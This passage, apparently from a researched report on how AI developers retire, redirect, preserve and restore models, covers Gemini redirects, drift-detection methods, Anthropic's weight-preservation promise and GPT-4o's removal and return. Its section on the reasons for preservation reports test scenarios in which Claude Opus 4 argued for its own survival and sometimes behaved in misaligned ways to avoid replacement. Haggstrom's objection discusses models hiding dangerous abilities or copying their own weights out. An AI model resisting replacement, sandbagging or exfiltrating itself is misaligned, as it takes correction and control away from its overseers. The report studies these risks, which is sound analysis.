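| `gemini-3.5-flash` | `gemini-3.6-flash` | 8 October 2026 |
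| `gemini-3.7-flash` | `gemini-3.8-flash` | 8 October 2026 |
| `gemini-2.5-pro` | `gemini-3.8-flash` | 1 December 2026 |
| `gemini-2.5-flash` | `gemini-3.5-flash-lite` | 1 December 2026 |
| `gemini-4-argon` | `gemini-4-carbon` | 15 December 2026 (planned) |

Google rerouted Gemini 3.7 Flash after only 56 days on general release, and its changelog has no earlier warning. Gemini 3.5 Flash is an even odder case, because Google used that name as its example of a stable model, the kind it recommends for most production applications.

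On 18 September, Google wrote that the two Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and that it would serve them "until further notice". It notified customers on 2 November and rerouted their requests to replacement models on 1 December. The replacements have their own prices and accept different settings. Google told customers to expect breaking changes in how the models call outside tools, so some rerouted requests may fail.

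Microsoft gives the customer a choice. On Foundry, an application calls a *deployment*, a label that the customer creates and attaches to a model version. Each standard deployment has one of three upgrade settings, which Microsoft's *Working with models* describes:

- `OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable` moves the deployment within two weeks of Microsoft choosing a new default version.
- `OnceCurrentVersionExpired` keeps the chosen version until it retires, then moves the deployment to the current default.
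- `NoAutoUpgrade` never moves it, so the deployment stops working when the version retires.

If the customer leaves the setting empty, Microsoft applies `OnceCurrentVersionExpired`, which keeps the deployment on the chosen version until that version's retirement date and then redirects it to another. Microsoft has used these settings on a large scale. Starting on 30 November 2023, it took three days to move the `gpt-4` deployments of customers who had chosen automatic upgrades from version 0314 to version 0613. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* also records plans for an "in-place upgrade" of one dated GPT-4 preview to the next, similar to what Google did a year later.

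Unusually, Foundry's documentation also covers returning to an earlier version. Microsoft keeps the previous major version available until its retirement date so that customers can switch back. The deployment's label stays the same, so nobody has to edit the application. For customers with reserved capacity, Microsoft moves the traffic between versions over 20 to 30 minutes.

Redirects are useful when an old model retires, because most customers would rather have a newer model's answer than an error, and some small applications have no one left to maintain them. But every redirect described here sends users from an older version to a newer one, so none of them provides a rollback.

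A redirect can prevent customers from rolling back to an earlier model. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026 and its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 10 November. From 15 December, after only 35 days of overlap, requests for Argon will go to Carbon, so customers will no longer be able to protect themselves by staying on the old version. If someone then finds a serious fault in Carbon, customers who request Argon will still get the faulty model, even if they never chose Carbon. If Google withdrew Carbon, requests for Argon would also fail unless Google redirected them to another model.

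An error at least lets the owner notice that something has happened. Anyone who depends on a redirected name can detect the change with a few lines of code that compare the model named in each reply with the one in the request.

### Looking for changes that nobody announced

The provider has usually published a notice of a redirect, but it is much harder for a customer to find out about a change that the provider made quietly or did not know about. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew attention to this problem in 2023 with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared versions of ChatGPT on several sets of test questions. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out that these versions were explicitly different. The paper is therefore better evidence about what happens to users of an alias, though people often cite it as proof that a fixed model drifts.

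*Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, describes a way to test whether two services, or one service at two times, give the same distribution of answers to the same prompts. The test takes a sample of answers from each and measures the distance between two answers by counting the positions at which they differ. It then checks whether answers from different samples are further apart than answers from the same sample. The customer needs only the text of the answers, but needs many of them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues estimate that hourly checks on one model would cost $146 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

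Their own method costs 14 cents. They send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the chances the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These numbers wobble a little from one request to the next even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages. For each of *n* tokens, take the average log probability in one batch of replies, *a*, and in a later batch, *b*. The score is the mean size of the difference:

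*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*a* − *b*|

In laboratory tests on 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models, this detected changes as slight as a single step of further training.

The team then ran it every hour for more than four months in 2025 on 189 endpoints (each a model as served by a particular provider) from ten providers. They looked only for large shifts, where *S* exceeded 1, meaning token probabilities had moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average, and was far above its usual level for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year.

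Of the 37 changes, 34 involved open-weight models. The hosting companies Chutes and Fireworks had the most, with 11 changes on 71 endpoints and 9 on 14, respectively. OpenAI had none on its 19 endpoints. At the average rate it would have had about six, so this is probably not luck. The result supports OpenAI's claim that its snapshots stay the same, at least as far as large changes are concerned. The ten providers did not include Anthropic or Google, so the findings don't cover Claude or Gemini's redirects.

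A suspected change may be harmless. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, which suggests a trivial software fix. The team asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter revealed log probabilities, so their 2026 method works from the text alone. It searches for prompts on which a model's two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest randomness setting, most prompts always produce the same token, even after a tiny change in the weights. When two tokens are tied, the output varies between them, and the same tiny change can make the model produce only one. Finding such prompts took fewer than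 1,500 requests on most of the commercial services they tried. They ran the method on 131 endpoints from 34 providers, at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier text-only methods.

Changes that affect only some requests are harder to catch. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of test requests an auditor needs:

*m* = ln(1/*δ*) / (*ε* × *q*)

Here *ε* is the share of requests that go to the substitute, *q* is the chance that one answer from the substitute reveals the substitution, and *δ* is the risk of missing it that the auditor will accept. Suppose *q* is one half and *δ* is 5%. If the substitute handles 16% of requests, the share that Anthropic's bugs affected at their peak, the auditor needs about 37 test requests. If it handles 1%, the auditor needs about 600. In the same work, rounding weights to 4 bits often left a detectable trace, which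 was clearer in larger models, although this depended on the model and the test prompts.

Few customers do any of this. One customer was using `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` to score short audio clips and noticed in summer 2026 that the results had become less consistent, although the settings had not changed since April. The customer had to ask on Google's forum, in *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?* (2026), whether Google had swapped the model and whether it offered a model name that always refers to the same version.

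The insurer could avoid that uncertainty by keeping a hundred old letters with known labels and running them through its backup model every week. If the score drops, the insurer learns before it needs the backup that the model has changed.

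## Promises to keep the weights of retired models

Notice periods and pinned names don't help once the developer has retired a model. If the developer retires the insurer's backup model before the insurer needs it, the insurer can get it back only if the developer restarts it from a stored file. The developer holds that file, so the insurer can't check that it exists and has to rely on what the developer has said.

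### What Anthropic promised

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in "significant internal use" from then on, for at least as long as the company exists.

The promise about public models has no starting date, so it should include models that had already been retired. According to its own list, Anthropic had retired twelve models by the day of the promise, from Claude 1.0 to the two versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5, and twenty by early December 2026. Anthropic did not say outright that it still had the weights of the first twelve, but it could hardly have made the promise otherwise. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, assumed and hoped that the company had been keeping them all along.

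The promise doesn't cover internal models from before November 2025, and Anthropic decides which later ones count as significant. The original wording also didn't clearly cover models for approved customers only, such as Claude Mythos Preview, because they are not quite public. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, restated the promise in January. The new wording covers any model that Anthropic has "deployed", which seems to include models for approved customers only.

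In January, Anthropic also added that it would try to preserve the weights even if the company ceased to exist. Mowshowitz had pointed out that gap in November and suggested that Anthropic arrange for someone else to take over the files. Anthropic's other change was an exception for "extreme cases", with a legal duty to delete the weights as its example.

That exception matters to anyone counting on a stored predecessor, because some withdrawals begin with a government order. Anthropic restored Claude Fable 5 nineteen days after the June 2026 order, so the model's weights had survived. But an order to delete a whole series would destroy the predecessors too.

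Anthropic has not promised to run the retired models whose weights it keeps, and says only that it "hopes" to make past models publicly available again at some point. Claude Opus 3 has stayed available since its retirement, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) does not commit Anthropic to doing the same for every model. Anthropic's promise to keep weights also sets no time limit for restoring a model in an emergency.

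The promise also does not provide for an outside check that the files exist and still load. Such a check would be fairly simple: once a year, an auditor could load each file, ask the model a fixed set of questions, and compare the answers with those recorded before it was retired. Without something like this, people might not discover a damaged file until they urgently need the model.

### The reasons behind the promise

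Anthropic gives four reasons, each a harm that retiring a model can cause. The first is a safety risk. Testers presented Claude Opus 4 with fictional scenarios in which another model was about to replace it. Claude argued for its own continued existence, especially when the replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario offered no other option, it resorted to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors". If models learn that their weights survive retirement, they may have less reason to resist it.

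The evidence for this reason comes from invented situations that left the model few choices. Mowshowitz accepts the reason but thinks Anthropic could have qualified its account of how willing Claude was to misbehave. The problem may also be shrinking. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and newer ones much less so, but suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer.

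The second reason is that users lose a model they value, and the third is that researchers lose the chance to study old models beside new ones. The fourth, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes, dismissed two of the four reasons as "bizarre science fiction" but fully supported archiving the weights.

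None of the four reasons is about going back to an earlier version in an emergency. The one about users comes closest, but it concerns people who miss an old model rather than people who have just lost a new one. This is probably why the promise sets no deadline for making a model available again. A researcher comparing generations of Claude can wait six months for an old model to start, but the insurer can't, because letters arrive every morning.

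The reasons for keeping weights also matter because they might not last. The essay *Model weight preservation* argues that the promise sets a good precedent but probably does AI systems themselves little direct good. It compares weights to DNA. Suppose a laboratory keeps a woman's DNA after her death and later uses it to create people with her genes, who live happy lives. She has not survived, and their happiness does not make up for anything she suffered.

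Unlike a person's DNA, a model's weights encode its psychology. The author replies that even an exact double in a distant galaxy, with the same genes and psychology, would not keep someone alive. An AI system that reasoned this way would take little comfort from a stored file, so the promise might do little to stop it resisting replacement. If Anthropic came to agree, its first and fourth reasons would be weaker.

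These doubts do not affect a rollback, because the insurer only wants a model that labels letters as the old one did, whether or not it is the same individual in any deeper sense. The second and third reasons for keeping the weights would still hold if the doubts were correct, and keeping the files costs so little that those two reasons may be enough.

### What other developers have said and done

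Mowshowitz wrote in November 2025 that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. A year later, that still appears to be true of promises to keep the weights of retired models.

OpenAI has no known policy on what happens to a model's weights after retirement. The nearest thing to one is a remark about GPT-4 only, reported in TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*. On 1 May 2025, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company would keep that model's weights "on a special hard drive" to give to historians. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked the company to publish a clear policy on the weights of deprecated models.

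The question matters in practice to users of GPT-4o. A copy of its weights should exist at least until October 2027, when Microsoft stops running the fine-tuned versions. After that, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the model is stored or deleted.

Google DeepMind does not appear to have said anything publicly about the weights of retired Gemini models. xAI, Meta and the main Chinese developers do not appear to have said anything about their retired models' weights either, but they have published the weights of many of their models, which can preserve a model without any promise from the developer.

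| Developer | Known promise to keep retired weights | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, except in extreme cases | None |
| OpenAI | A remark about GPT-4 only | Separate open models, but not its main ones |
| Google DeepMind | None | The smaller Gemma models, but not Gemini |
| xAI | None | Grok 1 and Grok 2.5 |
| Meta | None | Llama models |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu | None | Models in the Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM series |

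A company that hasn't promised to keep the weights of its retired models may still be keeping all of them, because its researchers have uses for old models and storage is cheap. But it could delete the weights at any time without breaking a promise, and no customer would find out.

vale.rocks' *AI model history is being lost* raises a further worry, which is that companies may not keep each intermediate snapshot, only the finished product. Intermediate versions could matter for a rollback. If a fault entered during the last stage of training, the best version to return to might be one from a few weeks earlier that the public never used. Anthropic's promise would cover such a version only if it had been in significant internal use.

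### Published weights

A user who has downloaded an open-weight model does not depend on the developer's promises, its retirement dates or even its survival.

Published weights are the most dependable way to keep an earlier model, provided that the developer publishes the one users want to keep. But xAI usually publishes an older generation after a newer one has become established, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). It published Grok 1 in 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025. Jiang, in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, notes that the company had called Grok 2.5 its best model of the previous year. Grok 3 had already been out for six months when users could download Grok 2.5.

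Elon Musk promised in August 2025 to open-source Grok 3 in about six months, and repeated the promise in February 2026. About a year after the first promise, Reddit users were still complaining that xAI had not kept it, according to *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a short summary of their discussion. A plan to publish an old model later is therefore a poor substitute for already having its weights.

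Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI released the weights of its open models in August 2025 but kept back the architecture, training data and methods behind its most advanced models. The insurer could store one of these open models as a last resort, but would have to test it from scratch because a different model had been sorting the letters.

Licences can also restrict how a business uses a released model. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* describes the Grok 2.5 licence as non-commercial, while Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* says it limits commercial derivatives. Either way, a business should have a lawyer read the licence before relying on the model as a backup.

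Published weights are useful to someone who needs an earlier model because the developer cannot get the copies back. This is a serious drawback if the earlier model turns out to have the same dangerous fault as the newer one, since the developer can stop serving it but others can still run their copies.

### What else has to be kept, and what it costs

To get an old model back, the developer needs most of the things in this table as well as the weights.

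| Part | What it does | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Specifies how the weights fit together in layers | Nobody knows what to do with the numbers |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into the numbered pieces the model learned from | The model reads and writes nonsense |
| Serving code | Loads the weights onto chips and computes the answers | Engineers have to write it again |
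| Compatible chips | Run the serving code | Engineers have to adapt the code to newer chips |
| Standing instructions and settings | Shape tone, length and the use of tools | The model works but behaves differently |
| Safeguards | Catch dangerous requests and answers | The model may be too risky to offer |
| Record of past answers | Shows how the model used to behave | Nobody can tell whether the restored model is faithful |

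The old model also needs a matching tokenizer, the small component that turns text into numbered pieces. If the model learned that piece number 5,012 means "claim" and a newer tokenizer uses that number for "Tuesday", mismatches like this will turn ordinary text into gibberish for the model.

Anthropic promises to keep the weights and a report on each retired model, including an interview in which the model can express preferences about future models. The promise does not mention the architecture or the code that runs the model, but *Model weight preservation* takes it to include both. That is sensible, since the weights would be nearly useless without them, but it would be better if Anthropic said so explicitly. A list of the model's known faults would also help anyone deciding whether to bring it back.

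Storage itself is easy. A weight is also called a parameter, and developers often store each one in two bytes. A model with a trillion parameters then needs

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes,

which fits on a single ordinary hard drive. Grok 2.5, which according to Beebom has 268 billion parameters, would need 536 gigabytes. Running it takes far more equipment than storing it. Chips with 80 gigabytes of memory are common in data centres, and it would take seven of them just to hold the weights.

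Anthropic does not publish the size of its models. If each of its twenty retired snapshots had a trillion parameters, which is probably too high for the early ones, and the company kept three copies of each, the total would be 120 terabytes. At an illustrative $20 per terabyte per month, storage would cost $28,800 a year.

*Model weight preservation* gives three chatbots' estimates of the cost of storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, all below $100 a year. The chatbots estimated that preserving all the hardware that runs the model would cost between a million and a hundred million times as much. These are guesses, but the storage estimates fit the calculation above, which also found that storage costs almost nothing by a large company's standards. A developer that deletes an old model is therefore unlikely to be doing it to save money.

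### Whether to destroy the weights of a dangerous model

The strongest argument for deleting the weights of retired models is security. Olle Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, thinks Anthropic's four reasons together make a considerable case for keeping weights. He rejects the first reason, however, arguing that if people have to adopt a policy for fear of provoking an AI, they should never have built and released it.

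Haggstrom begins his objection to the promise by arguing that the tests developers run before release can miss dangerous abilities. A capable model may hide what it can do, and since GPT-4 in 2023 people have kept discovering new abilities months after a model came out. He imagines that a Claude model has been in use for some time when someone discovers that it is extremely dangerous, perhaps because it can help build biological weapons or improve itself. Anthropic has to shut it down at once. If the company keeps the weights, an outsider might steal them, or the model itself or another AI might copy them to outside computers. Haggstrom argues that when the danger is severe enough, keeping the weights is reckless and Anthropic should break its promise. Because he finds this situation plausible, he concludes that Anthropic should not have made the promise.

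Theft is a realistic threat in one respect, because the file is small enough to copy quickly. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, two terabytes take about four and a half hours to copy. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, copying takes more than 18 days, which gives its security staff a much better chance of noticing.

A reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested going further and moving the dangerous model to a maximum-security site with no network connection, where safety researchers could study it until the developer deleted it on a fixed date. Laboratories in the United States and Russia keep smallpox samples for similar reasons. Taking the file offline rules out theft or escape over a network, but a dishonest employee could still walk out with a disk, and even that risk might be too great for the most dangerous models imaginable.

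*Model weight preservation* calls Haggstrom's worry "fairly compelling" but considers the counterargument that an unbreakable promise might make it easier to strike deals with AI systems that do not share human goals, because they could count on surviving. It responds that nobody would believe an unbreakable promise, and that one with safety exceptions would be more credible.

Anthropic's January wording makes an exception for "extreme cases." If these include a model too dangerous to store, Anthropic can delete it without breaking its promise, and the last step of Haggstrom's argument no longer applies. But the company's only example is a legal duty, so it is unclear whether danger alone would be enough. Anthropic could remove the doubt by naming danger as a second example.

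The dispute has limited bearing on users who need to go back to an earlier model, because a rollback requires the predecessor's weights and Haggstrom's argument concerns those of the withdrawn model. If Fable 5.2 proved too dangerous to keep, Anthropic could destroy its weights and still move its users to Fable 5.1. Anthropic could therefore accept Haggstrom's argument in full and still keep every safe model it has made.

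Sometimes, though, the two files can't be treated separately. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so destroying one's weights destroys the other's. More seriously, the predecessor may have the same dangerous ability as the withdrawn model. Haggstrom's argument then applies to both, and no one should go back to either.

Developers also have reasons not to destroy the withdrawn model too quickly. Investigators may need to run the same tests on it and its predecessor to find out whether the predecessor has the same fault. The withdrawal may also turn out to be mistaken or temporary. Anthropic could not have restored Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 if it had destroyed the model in June. People could also need the withdrawn model next year, as the predecessor to a newer one.

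A reasonable rule would be to take a dangerous model offline immediately, store it securely while examining it, and delete it only if the examination confirms a danger that no safeguard can contain. Taking it offline should remove most of the risk of theft, since a live model's weights are on many networked machines, while a stored copy can be kept on one disk in a safe. But if the model could plausibly help someone kill millions of people, Haggstrom is right that a developer should not wait for a leisurely investigation before deleting it.

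### Keeping a model without running it

Mowshowitz calls the promise an excellent first step, but thinks preserving some form of access to old models is harder and more important. He divides the cost of access into two parts. Engineers have to keep each old model compatible with changing systems, and the company has to either keep chips ready for the model at all times, which is expensive, or load it on request, which is slow and also expensive. He does not know even roughly how much this would cost, but still believes Anthropic should keep its major models available, if necessary at a higher price and with worse performance.

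Tessera and Janus (2025), in *On Deprecations*, go further and argue that developers should not retire models at all while so much about them is uncertain. They doubt that retiring Claude Sonnet 3.5 saved Anthropic any money, because it was still more popular than many newer models on the OpenRouter service at the time. They also note that customers of Amazon's Bedrock can pay in advance for dedicated chips. Amazon could start an old model from a stored image when such a customer wanted it, with little work for Anthropic.

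That arrangement would suit the insurer well, which could pay for the old model only in the weeks it needed it. But a company would have to find available chips during a withdrawal, when many others might also be looking for them.

Some people want Anthropic to publish the weights of its retired models, which would give everyone access at no further cost to the company. Mowshowitz considers this unrealistic because the files would reveal trade secrets. A trusted third party could run the models without publishing them, and Tessera and Janus report that Anima Labs and another group, Upward Spiral, have offered to help set up a foundation to do this. Because the foundation would have its own working copies, it could also keep old models running for people who want to return to them if the developer were in trouble.

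Tessera and Janus also object that being able to restore a model is different from restoring it. While the model is unavailable, its users move to other tools and rebuild their work around them. If Anthropic restored Claude Sonnet 4.5 two years from now, the weights would be unchanged, but the insurer might no longer have its instructions, its test letters or the staff who knew how the model behaved.

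## Putting a retired model back into service

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT within days of removing it in August 2025. The model had kept running in the meantime because OpenAI still sold it through the API. Restarting a model that no longer runs anywhere takes more steps, and there seems to be no public record of a frontier developer doing this with one of its main models.

### From a stored file to a working service

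The developer has to load the weights, make them work with its current software and chips, add safeguards, test the model, allocate enough chips to serve the model's users, and accept requests under the model's name again.

Before a model can answer, a server has to read it from storage and set it up, which engineers call a *cold start*. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He et al., 2026) reports cold starts of about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for those with around 70 billion, and 300 seconds for those with more than 400 billion.

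The time also depends on where the weights are stored. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports timings for a model with 8 billion parameters, and *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a much larger one at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company.

| Model | Where the weights were | Seconds until ready |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (16 GB) | The server's ordinary memory | 11 |
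| Qwen3-8B (16 GB) | Local storage | 139 |
| Qwen3-8B (16 GB) | Shared network storage | 201 |
| GLM-5.2 (373 GB) | The server's ordinary memory | 3–4 |
| GLM-5.2 (373 GB) | Disk | 244–277 |

The larger model starts from memory faster than the smaller one because Ant Group keeps its program in sleep mode on the server, while the smaller model's program had to start from scratch each time.

Faster disks have a limited effect on startup time. In *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026), reading the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model from a fast local disk took only 6.9 seconds of a 74.3-second startup. Compiling code for the chips took 24.4 seconds, and most of the remaining time was also spent setting up software.

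An archived model may first have to be copied to the server. At 100 gigabits per second, copying a two-terabyte file takes under three minutes. If the only copy is on a hard drive in a safe, copying it takes more than two hours at a read speed of 250 megabytes per second. Either delay is tolerable in an emergency that lasts for weeks.

All these timings are for models that the software already supported. No developer has published how long it takes to make an old model work with new software, which could well be the slowest step. *Economics of Claude 3 Inference*, an outside estimate prompted by Anthropic's plan to retire Claude Opus 3, assumes that the model still ran on software dating mostly from its release in March 2024. It considers later software improvements unlikely to be applied to a model already due for retirement. The old software probably still works a month after retirement,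 but after three years engineers might have to adapt the model to chips that did not exist when it was released.

Safeguards are easier to reattach in one respect, because a developer can put a current classifier in front of an older model without changing the weights. The developer still has to check that the classifier catches the tricks that work on that model. According to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs*, Anthropic added a new classifier when it restored Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and reopened access gradually across platforms. The nineteen days that Fable 5 was unavailable included work with regulators, so they are a poor guide to how long the engineering took.

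Testing can take an afternoon or several weeks, depending on what the developer wants to know. The simplest check is whether the model still behaves as it used to. Shi and colleagues put GLM-5.2 to sleep and woke it 100 times, asking one school maths question after each waking. It got 95% right, compared with 97% and 98% in two runs without sleep, and they attributed the difference to noise. They compared scores instead of exact answers because the model's wording could vary between runs even at the lowest randomness setting. A hundred questions can reveal serious damage but are too few to detect a slight decline. By the usual statistical standards, telling a true 97% from a true 95% takes about 1,500 questions per run. Checking whether an old model is safe against new attacks takes longer, and there are no public timings for it.

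Next the developer has to find chips. *Economics of Claude 3 Inference* assumes that Opus 3 has about a trillion parameters and estimates that one running copy needs 32 high-end chips, which can handle about 20 medium-length conversations at once. One copy could serve about 250 researchers if they used the model at unrelated times, but only 25 if, more realistically, their daily schedules and bursts of interest overlapped. If a newer model were withdrawn, one copy would serve even fewer people, because everyone who lost the newer model would turn to the old one in the same hour.

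Withdrawing a faulty model frees the chips it was using, but the developer may have to regroup them to fit the older model and may want to keep some to investigate the fault.

Restoring the model's old name should be the quickest step. The developer configures its router to accept the name again, or removes a redirect that was sending those requests to a newer model.

### GPT-4o's removal and return

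OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and, as it reached each account, removed eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. There was no notice period. If a user reopened an old conversation, ChatGPT continued it with the nearest GPT-5 model. (This was separate from April 2025, when OpenAI had taken back a faulty update to GPT-4o.)

Many users complained on Reddit, some because they relied on GPT-4o for creative work and conversation. Shortly before noon Pacific time on 8 August, Sam Altman replied there that OpenAI would bring it back for Plus subscribers (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). The model returned over the weekend of 9–10 August behind a setting for older models, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT's Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. On 12 August OpenAI put it back in the main menu for every paying tier,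 which VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* lists as Plus, Pro, Team, Enterprise and Edu.

OpenAI could bring GPT-4o back quickly because the model was still running. Willison noted on 8 August that the API still provided the old models, so OpenAI mainly had to put GPT-4o back in the menu and give ChatGPT enough chips to run it. Capacity did limit access to GPT-4.5, which Altman wrote was available only to subscribers to Pro, the $200-a-month plan, because "it costs a lot of GPUs".

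Altman also promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed GPT-4o again. VentureBeat reported that developers using `chatgpt-4o-latest`, a chat version of the model in the API, got about three months' notice that it would end on 16 February 2026. Paying ChatGPT users got only 15 days' notice, until 13 February. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April, but only in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose), according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

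Fifteen days is hard to call plenty of notice, since it is only one day more than the two weeks OpenAI gives as an example of short notice for previews. OpenAI said that it had built the qualities people missed into newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure may understate the demand, because by then only paying users could choose GPT-4o. If OpenAI counted free users in the total, the share among people who had the choice was higher. Even 0.1% of the 700 million weekly users that Willison mentioned in August 2025 would be 700,000 people.

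### Retired models that kept running

Claude Opus 3 also stayed in service without a break. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it on claude.ai for all paying users. Developers have to apply for API access, which Anthropic says it intends to grant liberally. Anthropic chose Opus 3 for its unusual character and the affection people had for it, not for its usefulness as a backup. Anthropic has not said how quickly it answers applications, so a company that wanted Opus 3 as a fallback should apply long before it needs one.

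A model can still be running after it leaves a chat menu. According to its *Release notes*, Anthropic removed Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from the Claude menu on 16 January 2026. It kept Opus 4 on its API for another 150 days and Opus 4.1 for another 201. While either model was still on the API, Anthropic could have returned it to the menu as easily as OpenAI returned GPT-4o.

According to an unconfirmed story, Claude Opus 4.6 disappeared from a model menu in May 2026 and then came back. Neither event appears in Anthropic's release notes for that month, though the notes might not include a brief error. Anthropic has never deprecated Opus 4.6 on its API. If the story is true, it is another case of a menu changing while the model kept running.

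These cases show that a developer can return a model that is still running to more users within days, but they don't show how long it takes to restart a stored one. The loading times suggest that a stored model could be loaded within hours, but people may need much longer to adapt the software, check the safeguards and approve the result. Someone planning for a withdrawal should ask whether any copy of the predecessor is still running, even if only for one customer or on another cloud.

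### Paying to keep access

A large customer may be able to arrange for such a copy. OpenAI says developers can "in some cases" get dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date and tells them to contact its sales team, but it does not list a price or say which models qualify. AWS says requests to a model on Amazon Bedrock fail after the model's end of life unless the customer has a private arrangement with the company that made it. A Bedrock customer who wants to keep using a Claude model therefore has to negotiate with Anthropic.

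Neither route suits a customer who starts looking after the model has been withdrawn. They would have to negotiate a contract while many other companies wanted the same model, and the developer could refuse.

The price is likely to rule out small customers. *Economics of Claude 3 Inference* puts the retail price of the 32 chips at $120 an hour, or about $88,000 a month if they run all the time. The insurer from the earlier examples would do better to test a newer model on its letters, but a bank whose fraud checks depended on one model might think the price worth paying.

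Such an arrangement could also benefit other users. While one customer pays for a copy of the model, the developer has to maintain the software needed to run it. If the developer later needed to offer that model to everyone, it could skip the slow work of adapting the software and begin by adding chips and updating the safeguards.

### What one more live model costs

Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. If so, that is a good reason not to keep all of them available, but keeping just one would be comparatively cheap.

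Suppose each old model costs the same amount, *c*, to keep running at a minimal level. Keeping *n* of them costs

*n* × *c*.

*Economics of Claude 3 Inference* estimates that the 32 chips needed to run one copy of Opus 3 cost Anthropic about $25,000 a month after discounts, or $300,000 a year. At that rate, running one copy of each of the twenty Claude models retired by early December 2026 would cost $6 million a year. This total is probably too high, since many of those models are likely smaller than Opus 3.

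The larger estimated cost is lost profit, because busier models could use the same chips. The estimated loss is $120,000 to $170,000 per copy, apparently each month. At that rate, one old model costs Anthropic $1.4 million to $2 million a year in lost profit, and twenty cost $29 million to $41 million. These are an outsider's rough guesses, but twenty models would cost twenty times as much as one whatever the true figure is.

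The gap also widens with time. At one release every 77 days, the recent pace of the Fable series, a developer that kept every version would add almost five a year, while one that kept only the most recently retired version would always have one extra model to run. Running that extra model would add cost but let the developer go back only a few months further, and a developer whose models stay live for a year already has several predecessors running.

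The cost also need not grow in proportion to the number of models. It does when each idle model holds its own chips, as at Ant Group, where Shi and colleagues studied about 1,000 rarely used model services on about 4,000 chips, or about four chips per service. Roughly three quarters of the services received no valid requests but occupied about 3,000 of the chips, because the company keeps them deployed for rollbacks and later tests.

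Many sleeping models can take turns on the same chips if their weights are kept in ordinary memory. *C2CServe* (2026) describes three weeks of traffic to 89 models at the Chinese company Alibaba, where one model was often busy while another was quiet. Shi and colleagues simulated a week of requests to the services that had traffic. If idle models woke in five seconds, they could release up to 48% of their chip time for other uses while still meeting fairly loose response-time targets. With a four-minute restart from disk, the figure fell to 8%.

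A predecessor kept only for emergencies can start much more slowly than these services, since users who had lost a model for weeks would gladly wait four minutes. It could stay inactive in memory or on disk, with the developer activating it for a weekly test. This would use few chips, but engineers would still have to keep each model compatible with changing software. That work probably grows with the number of models, so Anthropic's statement describes the engineering work better than the chip use.

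Sleeping also speeds up only the first copy. A server can wake one copy of GLM-5.2 in four seconds, but a developer moving millions of users to a predecessor needs many copies, and most of those would have to be loaded from disk onto chips that were doing other work.

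## Released models that were taken back

OpenAI took back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, and Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline in June 2026. Both companies still had earlier versions running, so neither had to restart a stored model. The cases differ in the kind of fault, who made the decision, and whether the withdrawn model came back.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

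OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness during its first year in ChatGPT, all under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each update involves new post-training, which is further training of an already capable model. The model first learns from good example answers. It then writes its own answers, which are scored, and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well.

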